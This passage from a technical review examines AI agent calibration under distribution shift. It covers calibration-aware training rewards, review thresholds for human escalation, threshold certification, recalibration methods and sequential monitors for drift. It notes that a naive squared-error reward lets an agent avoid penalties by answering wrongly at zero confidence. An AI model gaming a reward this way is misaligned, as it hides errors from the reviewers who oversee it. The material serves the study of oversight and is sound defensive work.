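| Code, AIME 2025 | accuracy | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% |
| | confidence when wrong | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | accuracy | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |
| | confidence when wrong | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Natural Questions is a set of factual questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition. Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while a code interpreter made it less confident. The differences between the first and last columns were statistically significant. With a review threshold of 0.90, the model's average confidence in its wrong Natural Questions answers would move from just below the threshold to well above it.

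The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. When code fails, the agent often gets an error message. A search nearly always returns text, whether or not it answers the question, and the agent may treat any text it gets as support. Passages that repeat words from the question can look like evidence even when they aren't.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, so the type of question could explain some of the difference. Without tools, the model was already more confident in its wrong maths answers (about 0.97) than in its wrong factual ones (about 0.87), which left more room for the maths figure to fall and the factual figure to rise. The last column also combines a new tool with new training. Only the first two columns compare the same model, and those changes were smaller: rises of 0.02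 and 0.05 with search, and falls of 0.05 to 0.06 with code.

Confidence on wrong answers and the calibration gap may also move in opposite directions. On Natural Questions, the model without search was only 15.5% accurate, and its gap was about 0.72 if it was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones. The trained search agent was more confident in its wrong answers but gave far fewer of them, and its ECE was 0.528, so its overall calibration had probably improved. On MATH-500, the untrained model's confidence on wrong answers fell when it got a code interpreter, but its accuracy fell more. By the same rough calculation, its gap grew from 0.34 to 0.43.

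Giving an agent a new tool could therefore shrink its overall calibration gap while making the remaining errors harder to catch with a review threshold.

### Rewarding the agent for good calibration

To reduce the overconfidence, *The Confidence Dichotomy* adds calibration to the agent's training reward. The simplest way is to score a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, then subtract the squared difference between that score and the agent's confidence. Under this rule, a correct answer with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. An agent can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

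On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached an ECE of 0.091 and an AUROC of 0.941, but its accuracy was 22.3%, about half that of the agent trained for correctness alone. It would have ranked first in the test if agents had been judged only on how well their confidence matched their correctness.

The researchers' alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

reward if correct = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

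reward if wrong = −β₂q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive, so a correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. With both weights set to 1, a correct answer at confidence 0.9 earns 1.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the confidence that maximizes the expected reward is

q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂)

With equal weights this is just p, so honest confidence pays best. Unequal weights would push confidence up or down.

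The new reward cut the 3B model's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.303 while accuracy rose from 43.1% to 45.5%. AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699, so the training did more than rescale every score by the same rule. The researchers also compared it with temperature scaling, a standard one-parameter correction, but set the parameter to 1.5 instead of fitting it to data. A fitted correction might have reduced ECE much more.

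The agents' stated confidences may also have become too extreme for a review threshold to be of much use. For most of the models trained with a calibration reward, ECE and the Brier score are almost identical (both are 0.303 here), which happens when nearly every stated confidence is 0 or 1. If so, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would send hardly any more cases to a person.

Even an agent trained to be calibrated was much less calibrated on harder problems. The agent, a version of the 3B model, solves maths problems with code. On MATH-500 it was right 76.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.057. On AIME 2025 its accuracy was 21.1% and its ECE was 0.519. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so mean confidence on MATH-500 was at least 0.71. The agent would have avoided most of the error on AIME if its confidence had fallen as much as its accuracy, but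 its confidence didn't fall that far. AIME has only 30 problems per year, but a 50-point error is too large to blame on the small sample alone.

### From an old copy of Wikipedia to live search

Of these studies, another experiment in *The Confidence Dichotomy* comes closest to testing a tool that changes during deployment. The agents learned to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers then tested them on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, first with the same local copy and then with Serper, a commercial interface to live web search. The agents, the questions and the way the agents stated confidence stayed the same.

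| Model | Training reward | Accuracy, local | ECE, local | Accuracy, live | ECE, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | correctness | 34.8% | 0.610 | 76.2% | 0.213 |
| | with calibration | 36.6% | 0.192 | 76.2% | 0.175 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | correctness | 40.7% | 0.441 | 70.3% | 0.204 |
| | with calibration | 40.9% | 0.150 | 71.0% | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-4B | correctness | 42.2% | 0.287 | 85.3% | 0.140 |
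| | with calibration | 41.8% | 0.106 | 85.0% | 0.034 |

Every agent was at least 29 points more accurate on these questions with live search, even though the researchers describe it as the noisier and more challenging environment.

The 3B agent trained only for correctness shows how calibration can improve without any improvement in confidence. If its miscalibration with the old copy of Wikipedia was all overconfidence, its mean confidence there was about 0.96, which fits the 0.95 to 0.97 it stated when wrong in the earlier tests. With live search, its mean confidence was at most 0.762 + 0.213 ≈ 0.98. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank because accuracy rose by 41 points, while confidence, which was already too high, rose by at most 2.

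Suppose an operator develops this agent with live search and later has to switch to an outdated local index. By the same numbers, accuracy would fall from 76% to 35%, but the agent would remain about as confident as before. Nearly all the additional errors would pass a review threshold of 0.90.

However, confidence can respond to a change of tool. Qwen3-4B's accuracy and ECE imply that, with the calibration reward, its mean confidence was at most 0.52 with the local copy and at least 0.82 with live search. Its confidence therefore rose by at least 30 points, while its accuracy rose by 43 points. Unlike a stale price feed, a search that fails to find an answer often returns visibly unhelpful text, and an agent can learn to react to that.

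The reward's benefits carried over unevenly to live search. With the local copy, the reward cut ECE by about two-thirds for all three models. With live search, it cut ECE by 18% for the 3B model, 14% for the 7B model and 76% for Qwen3-4B. It also raised the 3B model's AUROC with live search from 0.659 to 0.823, but the other two models had lower AUROCs than their counterparts trained only for correctness. The 7B agent's ECE rose slightly after the move, from 0.150 to 0.176, although live search was a much better tool. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so the increase doesn't show whether the agent had become underconfident.

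All of these agents use models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and give short answers. The researchers say they don't know how the pattern changes with larger models or longer work.

### Replacing the model

An operator may also replace an agent's model but keep the old calibrator, which predicts whether the agent will succeed. Zhang and colleagues report that their method helped with six models on SimpleQA and with two agent frameworks on GPQA. These results show that the method's features are useful in each case, but not that a calibrator fitted on one model's runs works on another's.

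Cao tests this directly for a predictor that monitors a coding agent as it works. After each step, one part of the predictor estimates the probability that the run will succeed, and another estimates the probability that it will fail. The run stops as soon as either estimate reaches 0.95. Stopping early saves money, but if the predictor is overconfident, unfinished work that would have failed will be accepted, or work that would have succeeded will be abandoned.

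The data are 4,989 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, by agents built on ten models. All ten attempted the same problems, so the tasks stay fixed while the agent changes, unlike in the benchmark swaps. Cao trained the predictor on some of the agents and applied it to one left out of training. The calibration gap is the predictor's confidence when it stops a run minus the share of such runs that end as predicted.

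Two agents' gaps might differ only because each agent was tested with a predictor trained on a different group. Cao therefore also left out two agents at a time and tested both with the same predictor. A label-shift correction, using each agent's true success rate, removed the part of the gap that a different base rate could explain. An operator wouldn't know that rate when switching models, so the correction can help diagnose the error but not fix it.

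The median difference between the two agents' corrected gaps was 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success (45 pairs) and 3.9 points for predictions of failure (35 pairs). Neither result met the criterion Cao had set in advance for broad differences between agents.

However, the predictor was notably overconfident in two combinations. It overestimated the chance of success for runs by GPT-5 mini, with a median corrected gap of 0.138, and the chance of failure for runs by Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of 0.111. With gaps of this size, if the predictor stopped runs at a corrected confidence of 0.95, only about 81% of the GPT-5 mini runs it stopped as successes would succeed, and about one in six of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs it stopped as failures would have succeeded.

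These two errors are compatible with the small medians. GPT-5 mini appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs, so even a very large error on its runs would barely affect the median. The result for the model about to replace the old one matters more to an operator than the typical result.

The errors kept the same sign when Cao changed the training agents, resampled the tasks, split them into halves and moved the stopping threshold. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although some of these tests are less independent than they appear. The median for GPT-5 mini summarizes nine tests with different training groups, all using the same GPT-5 mini runs. These nine tests show that the error doesn't depend on which other agents the predictor learned from, but they provide less evidence about new runs. The two cases also stood out among 20 combinations of agent and prediction, so the size of their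 gaps may be partly luck.

Cao then looked for the same errors on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using a dataset of 15,889 usable runs by 29 models in one agent framework. The success predictor never became confident enough to stop a run by the model in question, so there was no gap to measure. The failure predictor did stop runs, but its error didn't meet the criterion for a persistent gap. Because the errors didn't replicate, they can't be treated as fixed properties of GPT-5 mini or Claude Opus 4.6. They may depend on the combination of model, task and predictor. If so, an operator would have to measure the gap again after changing any of the three.

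## Experiments on review thresholds and recalibration under shift

Replacing an agent's model can change its review threshold as well as its confidence. Some operators set no threshold and let the agent decide when to ask a person, so the threshold is an unwritten property of the model.

### The threshold inside the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured such thresholds in eight language models. Each model made a binary prediction, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. The model then saw its prediction and chose to act on it or escalate. The models used no tools, so the task was much simpler than most agents' work.

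A model may escalate because its confidence in its answer is low or because the confidence it requires before acting is high. To separate the two, the researchers added a hint giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, for example 91%. They fitted a straight line to escalation rate against stated accuracy and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

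Suppose a model escalates 80% of cases when the hint gives its accuracy as 60%, and 30% when the hint gives it as 90%. A straight line through these two points crosses 50% escalation at a stated accuracy of 78%. If the model escalates 40% of cases without a hint, the same line implies that it estimates its own accuracy at 84%. If its actual accuracy is 76%, it is overconfident by 8 points.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
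|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even with a hint that the rule is always right. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. An operator who replaced Qwen3.5-9B with the larger model from the same family would raise the threshold by 25 points without changing the instructions.

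The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. These estimates were largely unrelated to the models' escalation thresholds. For example, Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate but still escalated most cases. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but the gap ranged from −38 points on one group of loans to +27 on one group of comments.

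These figures are rough. Some of the escalation curves went up and down, which a straight line doesn't show. The method also assumes that a model treats the accuracy stated in a hint the same way as its own belief.

Instructions can change the confidence threshold above which an agent acts without review. If an error is four times as bad as a review, the threshold should be 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking for review in 62% of cases. Telling it the ratio raised this to 64%, letting it reason at length left it at 62%, and doing both raised it to 79%. Doing both raised GPT-5-mini from 65% to 87%.

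Training worked better still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and escalating if the result is above 1. The model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every task, including film preferences, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, it was right only about 84% of the time on the two tasks tested. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that figure.

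An outdated hint would probably do the same damage, although the experiment didn't include one. Suppose the hint gives accuracy as 95% when it has fallen to 80%, and an error is as bad as ten reviews. The agent would calculate an expected loss of 0.5 reviews for acting alone, when the correct figure is 2.

### A frozen threshold on new cases

An operator's threshold can fail on new cases even without drift, because it may have fitted chance features of the cases used to choose it. Chatrath and colleagues tested this with 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agents had to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents used tools to search patient records, then gave one of four verdicts and their confidence in it. The researchers split the audits at random into two halves of 375, chose each agent's threshold on one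 half, and tested it unchanged on the other.

They required more than a good average. The combined reliability of the agent and its reviewers had to have a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 76%, with reviewers assumed to get 90% of their cases right. The agent GLM-5.2 shows how this works:

1. It handled 334 of the 375 cases alone and got about 249 right, or 74.6%.
2. The lower confidence bound on that success rate is about 70.4%.
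3. Reviewers took the other 41 cases. The bound on the whole system is 0.891 × 0.704 + 0.109 × 0.90 ≈ 0.725.

The agent failed the test, although its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target. Even perfect reviewers would have raised the bound only to about 74%, because they saw so few cases.

To allow for such losses, the researchers chose thresholds that beat the target by 5 percentage points on the first half. Across 496 combinations of agent and target, 95% passed on the second half, compared with 46% without the margin. The other 54% were not necessarily unreliable, because a system whose true reliability exactly equals the target has only about a 5% chance of passing such a test.

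Agents with similar accuracy needed different amounts of review. On the first half, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 72.8%. To meet the 76% target, Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to reviewers and GPT-5.4 sent 39.2%, about a third more. Sonnet 5's confidence ranked its successes above its failures more often, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to review.

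The agents didn't need calibrated confidence to pass. They were clearly overconfident overall, but 14 of the 16 passed while still handling some cases alone.

But a threshold on a miscalibrated score depends on the mix of cases staying the same. Here are the results on the second half, averaged over all the agents:

| Agent's verdict | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.89 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
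| No | 0.89 | 0.66 | +0.23 |
| Not enough data | 0.84 | 0.54 | +0.30 |
| Medically ambiguous | 0.80 | 0.34 | +0.46 |

The agents were almost equally confident in their "yes" and "no" verdicts, but the "no" verdicts were wrong more than twice as often. If half the verdicts were "yes" and half "no", mean confidence would exceed accuracy by about 14 points. If 80% were "no", the gap would grow to about 19 points, while mean confidence would hardly change.

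### Changing the reviewers or the rules

Chatrath and colleagues didn't measure how well reviewers did. They repeated the whole procedure with different assumptions about the reviewers' success rate:

| Assumed reviewer success | Average share of cases reviewed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76% |
| 85% | 65% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 100% | 39% |

When reviewers were right 80% of the time, the procedure sent every case to review in 311 of the 496 combinations. The reviewer accuracy needed also varied between agents. At the 76% target, GPT-5.5's threshold would have passed with reviewers who were right 66% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Luna's needed 89% accuracy. If tired reviewers slipped from 90% to 85%, only GPT-5.5's threshold would still pass.

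Rescoring the same runs with a stricter definition of success gives some idea of what happens when the rules change. Under this definition, a correct verdict counted as a failure if the agent had made a serious error in its investigation. Success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 points. AUROC changed by no more than 0.032 for any agent, so the confidence scores ranked the runs about as well as before. But the average share of cases that needed review rose from 53% to 70%. At the 76% target, the share for two Gemini Flash agents rose from about 38% to 100%. An operator could keep the confidence score but would have to choose a new review threshold.

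### How to certify a threshold

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on cases that differed from those used to choose them. Their language models picked one answer from a fixed list and gave a probability for each option, as a model called Jev does. These were single decisions, so the results apply only by analogy to agents that take many steps.

The aim is to keep selective risk, the error rate among the cases that the model handles alone, below a limit such as 10%. The method is called Learn-then-Test, and it works as follows:

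1. Split the cases with known outcomes into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a score that predicts errors, and pick several candidate thresholds.
3. On the second half, start with the strictest candidate. Count the cases it accepts and the errors among them, and calculate a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is below the limit, move on to the next candidate, which accepts more cases. Stop at the first failure.
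5. Use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, send everything to review.

With invented numbers and a 10% limit, the second half might give these results:

| Candidate | Cases accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | pass |
| Medium | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | pass |
| Loose | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | fail |

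The operator would use the medium threshold. The loose one had an observed error rate below 10%, but with 300 cases its true rate could easily be higher.

Testing several candidates would normally increase the chance of approving a bad one, but the fixed order prevents this. The procedure can choose a threshold that is too risky only if the first candidate in the list whose true error rate is above the limit passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same population as those in the second half.

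Certifying a low error limit takes many labels. Even with no errors, a threshold must accept at least 45 cases to be certified at a 5% limit. Saeed and colleagues had 400 familiar cases in their second half, but their main method certified no threshold at this limit in five of six runs. In one of those runs, the strictest candidate failed and ended the procedure, although later candidates would have passed. With no certified threshold, the models answered nothing and so never exceeded the limit, which an operator counting only violations would have taken for success.

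### Certified thresholds after a shift

The main tests used a 10% limit and two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each model was trained three times, and each trained version was tested on nine changed test sets, for 27 tests per model. The test sets included bank customers' messages with 77 possible labels, news stories with different proportions of topics, and familiar questions with reordered or reworded options. The labelled cases came from familiar tasks and from two extra tasks that stood in for future changes.

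In the table, "over" is the number of tests in which the error rate was above 10%, and "answered" is the average share of cases that the model handled alone.

| Score and threshold | 0.6B: answered | error rate | over | 4B: answered | error rate | over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, all labels pooled | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, all labels pooled | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |
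| Conformal prediction sets | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, threshold chosen by population | 33% | 5.2% | 4 | 60% | 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for every case | 33% | 5.8% | 3 | 53% | 3.8% | 2 |

The average error rates look better than the individual test results because a test in which the model answered nothing counts as zero error.

The first two rows use the same certification procedure, and the two scores rank cases almost equally well within each test set. But the small model broke the limit three times as often with the first score. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the highest option probability means something different when a question has 4 options than when it has 77. The learned score also uses the number of options and the margin between the top two.

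Conformal prediction sets failed for another reason. With this method, the model lists every plausible answer and acts only if the list contains exactly one. The method limits how often the correct answer is missing from the list across all cases, but it does not limit the error rate among the cases where the model acts.

For some changes, no threshold on these scores would have helped much. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, the small model was wrong on 30–60% of the decisions in its most confident 5%. Another test removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. An invoice agent would face a similar situation if its catalogue no longer contained the right account. With the full method, both models still answered about 60% of these questions. The larger model declined between 14% and 72% of them, depending on which of the three training runs was used.

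### One strict threshold or several

SHIFT-JEV was designed to choose thresholds by population. It compared each input with reference cases and, if the input looked familiar, used the threshold certified on familiar tasks. Otherwise, it used the stricter of that threshold and one certified on the stand-in tasks. This routing made little difference, partly because the stand-in threshold was often no stricter than the familiar-task threshold.

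Applying the stricter threshold to every case worked better. The small model exceeded the 10% limit in 3 tests instead of 4, and the larger model exceeded it in 2 instead of 6. The larger model also answered fewer cases, 53% instead of 60%.

The evidence for this rule is weak. Saeed and colleagues found it by recalculating thresholds after the main tests, and say it needs confirmation on other shifts. Five of the larger model's six violations came from a single training run. The runs also shared the same test questions, and some test sets had as few as 153 cases. Even with a true error rate of 8%, a model has about an 18% chance of exceeding 10% errors on a 100-case test.

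SHIFT-JEV made these choices without outcomes from the changed populations, so the result also isn't evidence against setting separate thresholds from fresh outcomes. In a later experiment, the researchers retrained the models on three of the new tasks and certified thresholds with 160 labelled cases from each population. On customer requests, half of which fell outside the listed options, the retrained models answered no cases under the old thresholds. Under the new ones, they answered 45% and 67% of cases, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%.

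The other results were worse. On the financial tweets, the small model answered only about 5 of 400 cases and got 2 wrong, and the larger one answered about 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. On the familiar tasks, the small model's error rate was 11.6%, above the limit.

Saeed and colleagues also simulated streams of cases in which an alarm switched the system to the stricter threshold. The switch helped less when the models were confidently wrong. On exam questions from many academic subjects, the share of streams with more than 10% errors after the change fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

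### Three ways to refit a score

An operator can change the scores to match the new success rates instead of moving the threshold. The three usual methods all learn a curve that maps confidence to success rate. They are easiest to describe with log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the original confidence. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one fitted number T:

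new confidence = σ(z / T)

With T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81, 0.80 becomes 0.67, and 0.50 stays the same. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method can only pull scores towards 0.50 or push them away from it.

**Platt scaling** fits a slope and a shift:

new confidence = σ(az + b)

The shift b lets Platt scaling raise or lower all the scores. In the earlier example, the base rate fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and the success rate at a confidence of 0.90 fell to 0.77. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = ln(1.5 / 4) ≈ −0.98 corrects every score exactly. Temperature scaling can't correct all the scores at once. With T = 1.81 it also turns 0.90 into 0.77, but it turns 0.60 into 0.56, where the success rate is now only 0.36.

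**Isotonic regression** assumes no particular shape for the curve relating confidence to success rate, except that it never goes down. It sorts cases by confidence and replaces each score with the observed success rate. If a higher score has a lower success rate than the score before it, the method merges the two and gives both their average. It usually needs more labelled cases than the other methods because of its flexibility.

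All three methods need outcomes from random audits as well as from the clerks' reviews.

Saeed and colleagues tested how well calibration learned on familiar tasks carries over to changed ones. Before fine-tuning, the small model had an average ECE of 0.289 under shift. Fine-tuning on the familiar tasks lowered this to 0.126, and temperature scaling lowered it further to 0.087. For the larger model, the figures were 0.182, 0.126 and 0.078. Neither step used outcomes from the changed test sets. Even after these corrections, ECE was higher when the subject changed (0.08 to 0.17) than on familiar tasks (0.02 to 0.04).

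On the bank messages, the repair cut the small model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.11 but barely changed its accuracy, which rose from 18% to 19%. Its mean confidence after the repair was therefore at most 0.30. Low confidence is right for a model that is usually wrong, and it sends the work to people, but it doesn't make the model more useful on these messages.

### What refitting can't recover

Dey and colleagues divide the Brier score into three parts:

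Brier score = noise + hidden information + mapping error

Noise is the uncertainty that would remain even with the best use of all the available inputs. Hidden information is the grouping loss described earlier, which comes from differences between cases that share a score. Mapping error is the squared difference between each score and the actual success rate of cases with that score. Refitting can reduce only the mapping error, and refitting with a curve that never decreases may not remove all of it.

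In the earlier ranking example with two suppliers, invoices scored 0.94 succeed 60% of the time and invoices scored 0.80 succeed 80% of the time. We assume that there are equal numbers of invoices at each score and that invoices with the same score are equally hard.

| Repair | New confidences | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 and 0.80 | 0.258 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.210 |
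| Any curve allowed | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.200 |

Isotonic regression removes most of the avoidable error and gives perfect calibration, but it assigns both suppliers the same confidence. The unrestricted curve separates them because their scores happen to differ. If both scored 0.94, every curve would give them the same new confidence, and the best possible Brier score would be 0.210. Removing the remaining 0.01 of avoidable error would then require another input, such as the supplier's name.

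Dey and colleagues found the same limit in experiments with several language models. Predictors that used richer information could give better confidence estimates, but reducing what they had learned to a curve that depends only on the original score could remove the improvement. By contrast, most of the 50-point error after the earlier move from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam was mapping error, which refitting can reduce.

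### Refitting without new outcomes

When outcomes from the new environment aren't available, Dey and colleagues propose training a separate predictor of correctness on old labelled cases, running it on new unlabelled ones, and fitting an isotonic curve to its predictions. The predictor can be wrong on individual cases as long as its errors average out among cases with the same confidence.

A renumbered catalogue would break that condition, because the predictor can't tell the new invoices from the old ones.

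Dey and colleagues prove that no other curve can avoid this. Suppose the success rate at some score could be either 94% or 60%, and the unlabelled cases and the predictor's output would look the same either way. The safest single confidence is the midpoint, 0.77, which is off by 17 percentage points in both cases and adds 0.17² ≈ 0.029 to the Brier score.

They therefore recommend checking any repair against labelled cases from the new environment before using it. Their test keeps a running measure of evidence that the repair lowers the squared error. Suppose the repair changes every confidence from 0.90 to 0.80. With one of the settings they use, each failure multiplies the evidence by about 1.45 and each success by about 0.92. When only one repair is proposed, the evidence must reach 20 to limit the risk of adopting a repair that doesn't help to 5%. Their full test averages five such measures.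 If the true success rate is 80%, reaching 20 will typically take several hundred labelled cases, because changing 0.90 to 0.80 improves the Brier score by only 0.01.

Across 47,400 replays with different allocations of data, the test adopted a repair that lowered the error on held-out cases 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more standard confidence bound.

### Better calibration, worse decisions

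A repair that lowers the squared error can still worsen decisions about which cases to review, as Dey and colleagues also found. In an invented example, an agent gives 100 invoices a day a confidence of 0.95, and 95 of them are correct. It gives another 100 a confidence of 0.80, but only 50 are correct. An error costs 10, a review costs 1, and clerks review only invoices with a confidence below 0.90. The daily cost is therefore 50 for errors in the first group and 100 for reviews of the second.

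Temperature scaling with T = 2, close to the best setting for the Brier score here, lowers the confidences to 0.81 and 0.67. The average mapping error falls from 0.045 to 0.023. But the first group is now below the threshold too, so clerks review all 200 invoices and the daily cost rises from 150 to 200. The operator could avoid this by moving the threshold to any value between 0.67 and 0.81, which would restore the original decisions.

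## Monitors that compare confidence with outcomes

An operator can recalibrate an agent or move its review threshold only after noticing that calibration has changed. The most direct way to detect a change is to compare the agent's confidence with outcomes in a random audit sample. This requires verified outcomes soon after the agent acts, and a rule for deciding when a run of failures is too long to be chance.

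### Why a daily test ends in a false alarm

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms only if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If an operator runs a separate test on each day's audits, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Testing all the audits so far, instead of only the latest ones, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly because consecutive tests share most of their data. But a test with a fixed threshold will still eventually raise a false alarm. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running average of a stable stream will sooner or later stray from the stream's true mean by any fixed number of standard errors.

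Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of yes-or-no outcomes with a constant 60% success rate. They calculated a standard lower confidence bound on that rate, allowing a 10% chance of error. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. But when they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 cases, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose past 10%.

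They also tried dividing the 10% among the successive checks. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the later allowances are so small that more data no longer makes the bound tighter. Shrinking the allowances more slowly, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, avoids this but still gives a much looser bound than a method designed for continuous checking.

### An e-process worked by hand

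An e-process is a running measure of evidence against the claim that nothing has changed. An operator can check it after every case without inflating the false-alarm rate. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the agent's calibration at odds that would be fair if the agent were calibrated. The more the gambler's money grows, the stronger the evidence that the agent is miscalibrated.

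Take cases with a stated confidence of 0.95, and bet that the true success rate is 0.80. As in the earlier calculation of how much one failure proves, each outcome multiplies the evidence by its probability under the bet divided by its probability under the stated confidence, which is 4 for a failure and about 0.84 for a success. Nine audits might go like this:

| Audit | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
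| 1 | success | 0.84 |
| 2 | failure | 3.37 |
| 3 | success | 2.84 |
| 4 | success | 2.39 |
| 5 | success | 2.01 |
| 6 | failure | 8.05 |
| 7 | success | 6.78 |
| 8 | success | 5.71 |
| 9 | failure | 22.8 |

The operator raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20, which happens here at the ninth audit.

If the agent is calibrated, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the evidence reaches 20. The average holding is still 1 at any later date. If the gambler has reached 20 by that date with probability P, the average must be at least 20P, because the holding is never negative. So P is at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds for every date, so the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality.

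The limit also holds if the agent is underconfident. At a true success rate of 97%, the average multiplier is 0.94, so the evidence tends to shrink.

To estimate how long detection takes, it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. If the bet is right and 80% of cases succeed, each case adds on average

0.20 × ln 4 + 0.80 × ln 0.842 ≈ 0.140

An alarm requires the logarithm of the evidence to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which takes about 3.00 / 0.140 ≈ 21 audited cases. This estimate is slightly low because the last failure before the alarm usually pushes the evidence well past 20. Allowing for that raises the average to about 26 cases, or roughly four days at seven audits a day. A single test of fixed size needed 27 audits for an 80% chance of detecting the same drop, and its results could be checked only once.

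The cases can have different confidence levels. For a case marked 0.70, the operator would divide by 0.70 and 0.30 instead, and choose a matching bet. The cases do need to be close to independent, or at least unpredictable from earlier outcomes. Suppose one batch of invoices in 20 is entirely wrong and the operator audits three invoices from each batch. A single bad batch then multiplies the evidence by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, although the overall error rate is still 5%. Auditing one invoice per batch avoids this.

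### When the bet is wrong

A wrong bet does not cause extra false alarms, but it can miss real drift. Suppose the success rate falls only to 90%. Each case then changes the logarithm by

0.10 × ln 4 + 0.90 × ln 0.842 ≈ −0.016

With a bet on an accuracy of 0.80, the evidence tends to grow only if the agent's error rate is above about 11%, so here it tends to shrink even though the error rate has doubled. A bet on 0.90 would detect this smaller drop in accuracy in about 145 cases.

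An operator who doesn't know how large the drop will be can divide the starting unit among several bets. The average of several e-processes is itself an e-process, so the 5% limit still holds. With a third of a unit on each of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, the total is certain to reach 20 once any one of the three has grown by a factor of 60. Ignoring the overshoot, the approximate numbers of audited cases are:

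| True success rate | Bet on 0.80 only | Three bets | Best single bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | usually no alarm | 198 | 145 |
| 0.80 | 21 | 29 | 21 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Hedging requires eight extra cases when 0.80 would have been right, but it lets the monitor detect the drop to 0.90. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) also describes "plug-in" bets, which the monitor sets using earlier cases. These bets are valid as long as the monitor places each one before it receives the outcome.

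Averaging also helps when checking 20 suppliers at once. The operator can run one e-process per supplier and raise an alarm when the average of the e-processes reaches 20, which happens at the latest when one supplier's evidence reaches 400. If that supplier's error rate rises from 5% to 45% and the bet is tuned to the new rate, its evidence reaches 400 after about nine audits of its invoices.

With enough data, a monitor that adapts its bets will also detect deviations too small to matter. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) recommends setting a tolerance in advance. An operator who accepts a 93% success rate on cases marked 0.95 would test against 0.93. A failure then multiplies the evidence by 0.20 / 0.07 ≈ 2.9 and a success by 0.80 / 0.93 ≈ 0.86. Detecting a drop to 80% takes about 33 cases, compared with 21 when testing against 0.95.

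### When the change comes late

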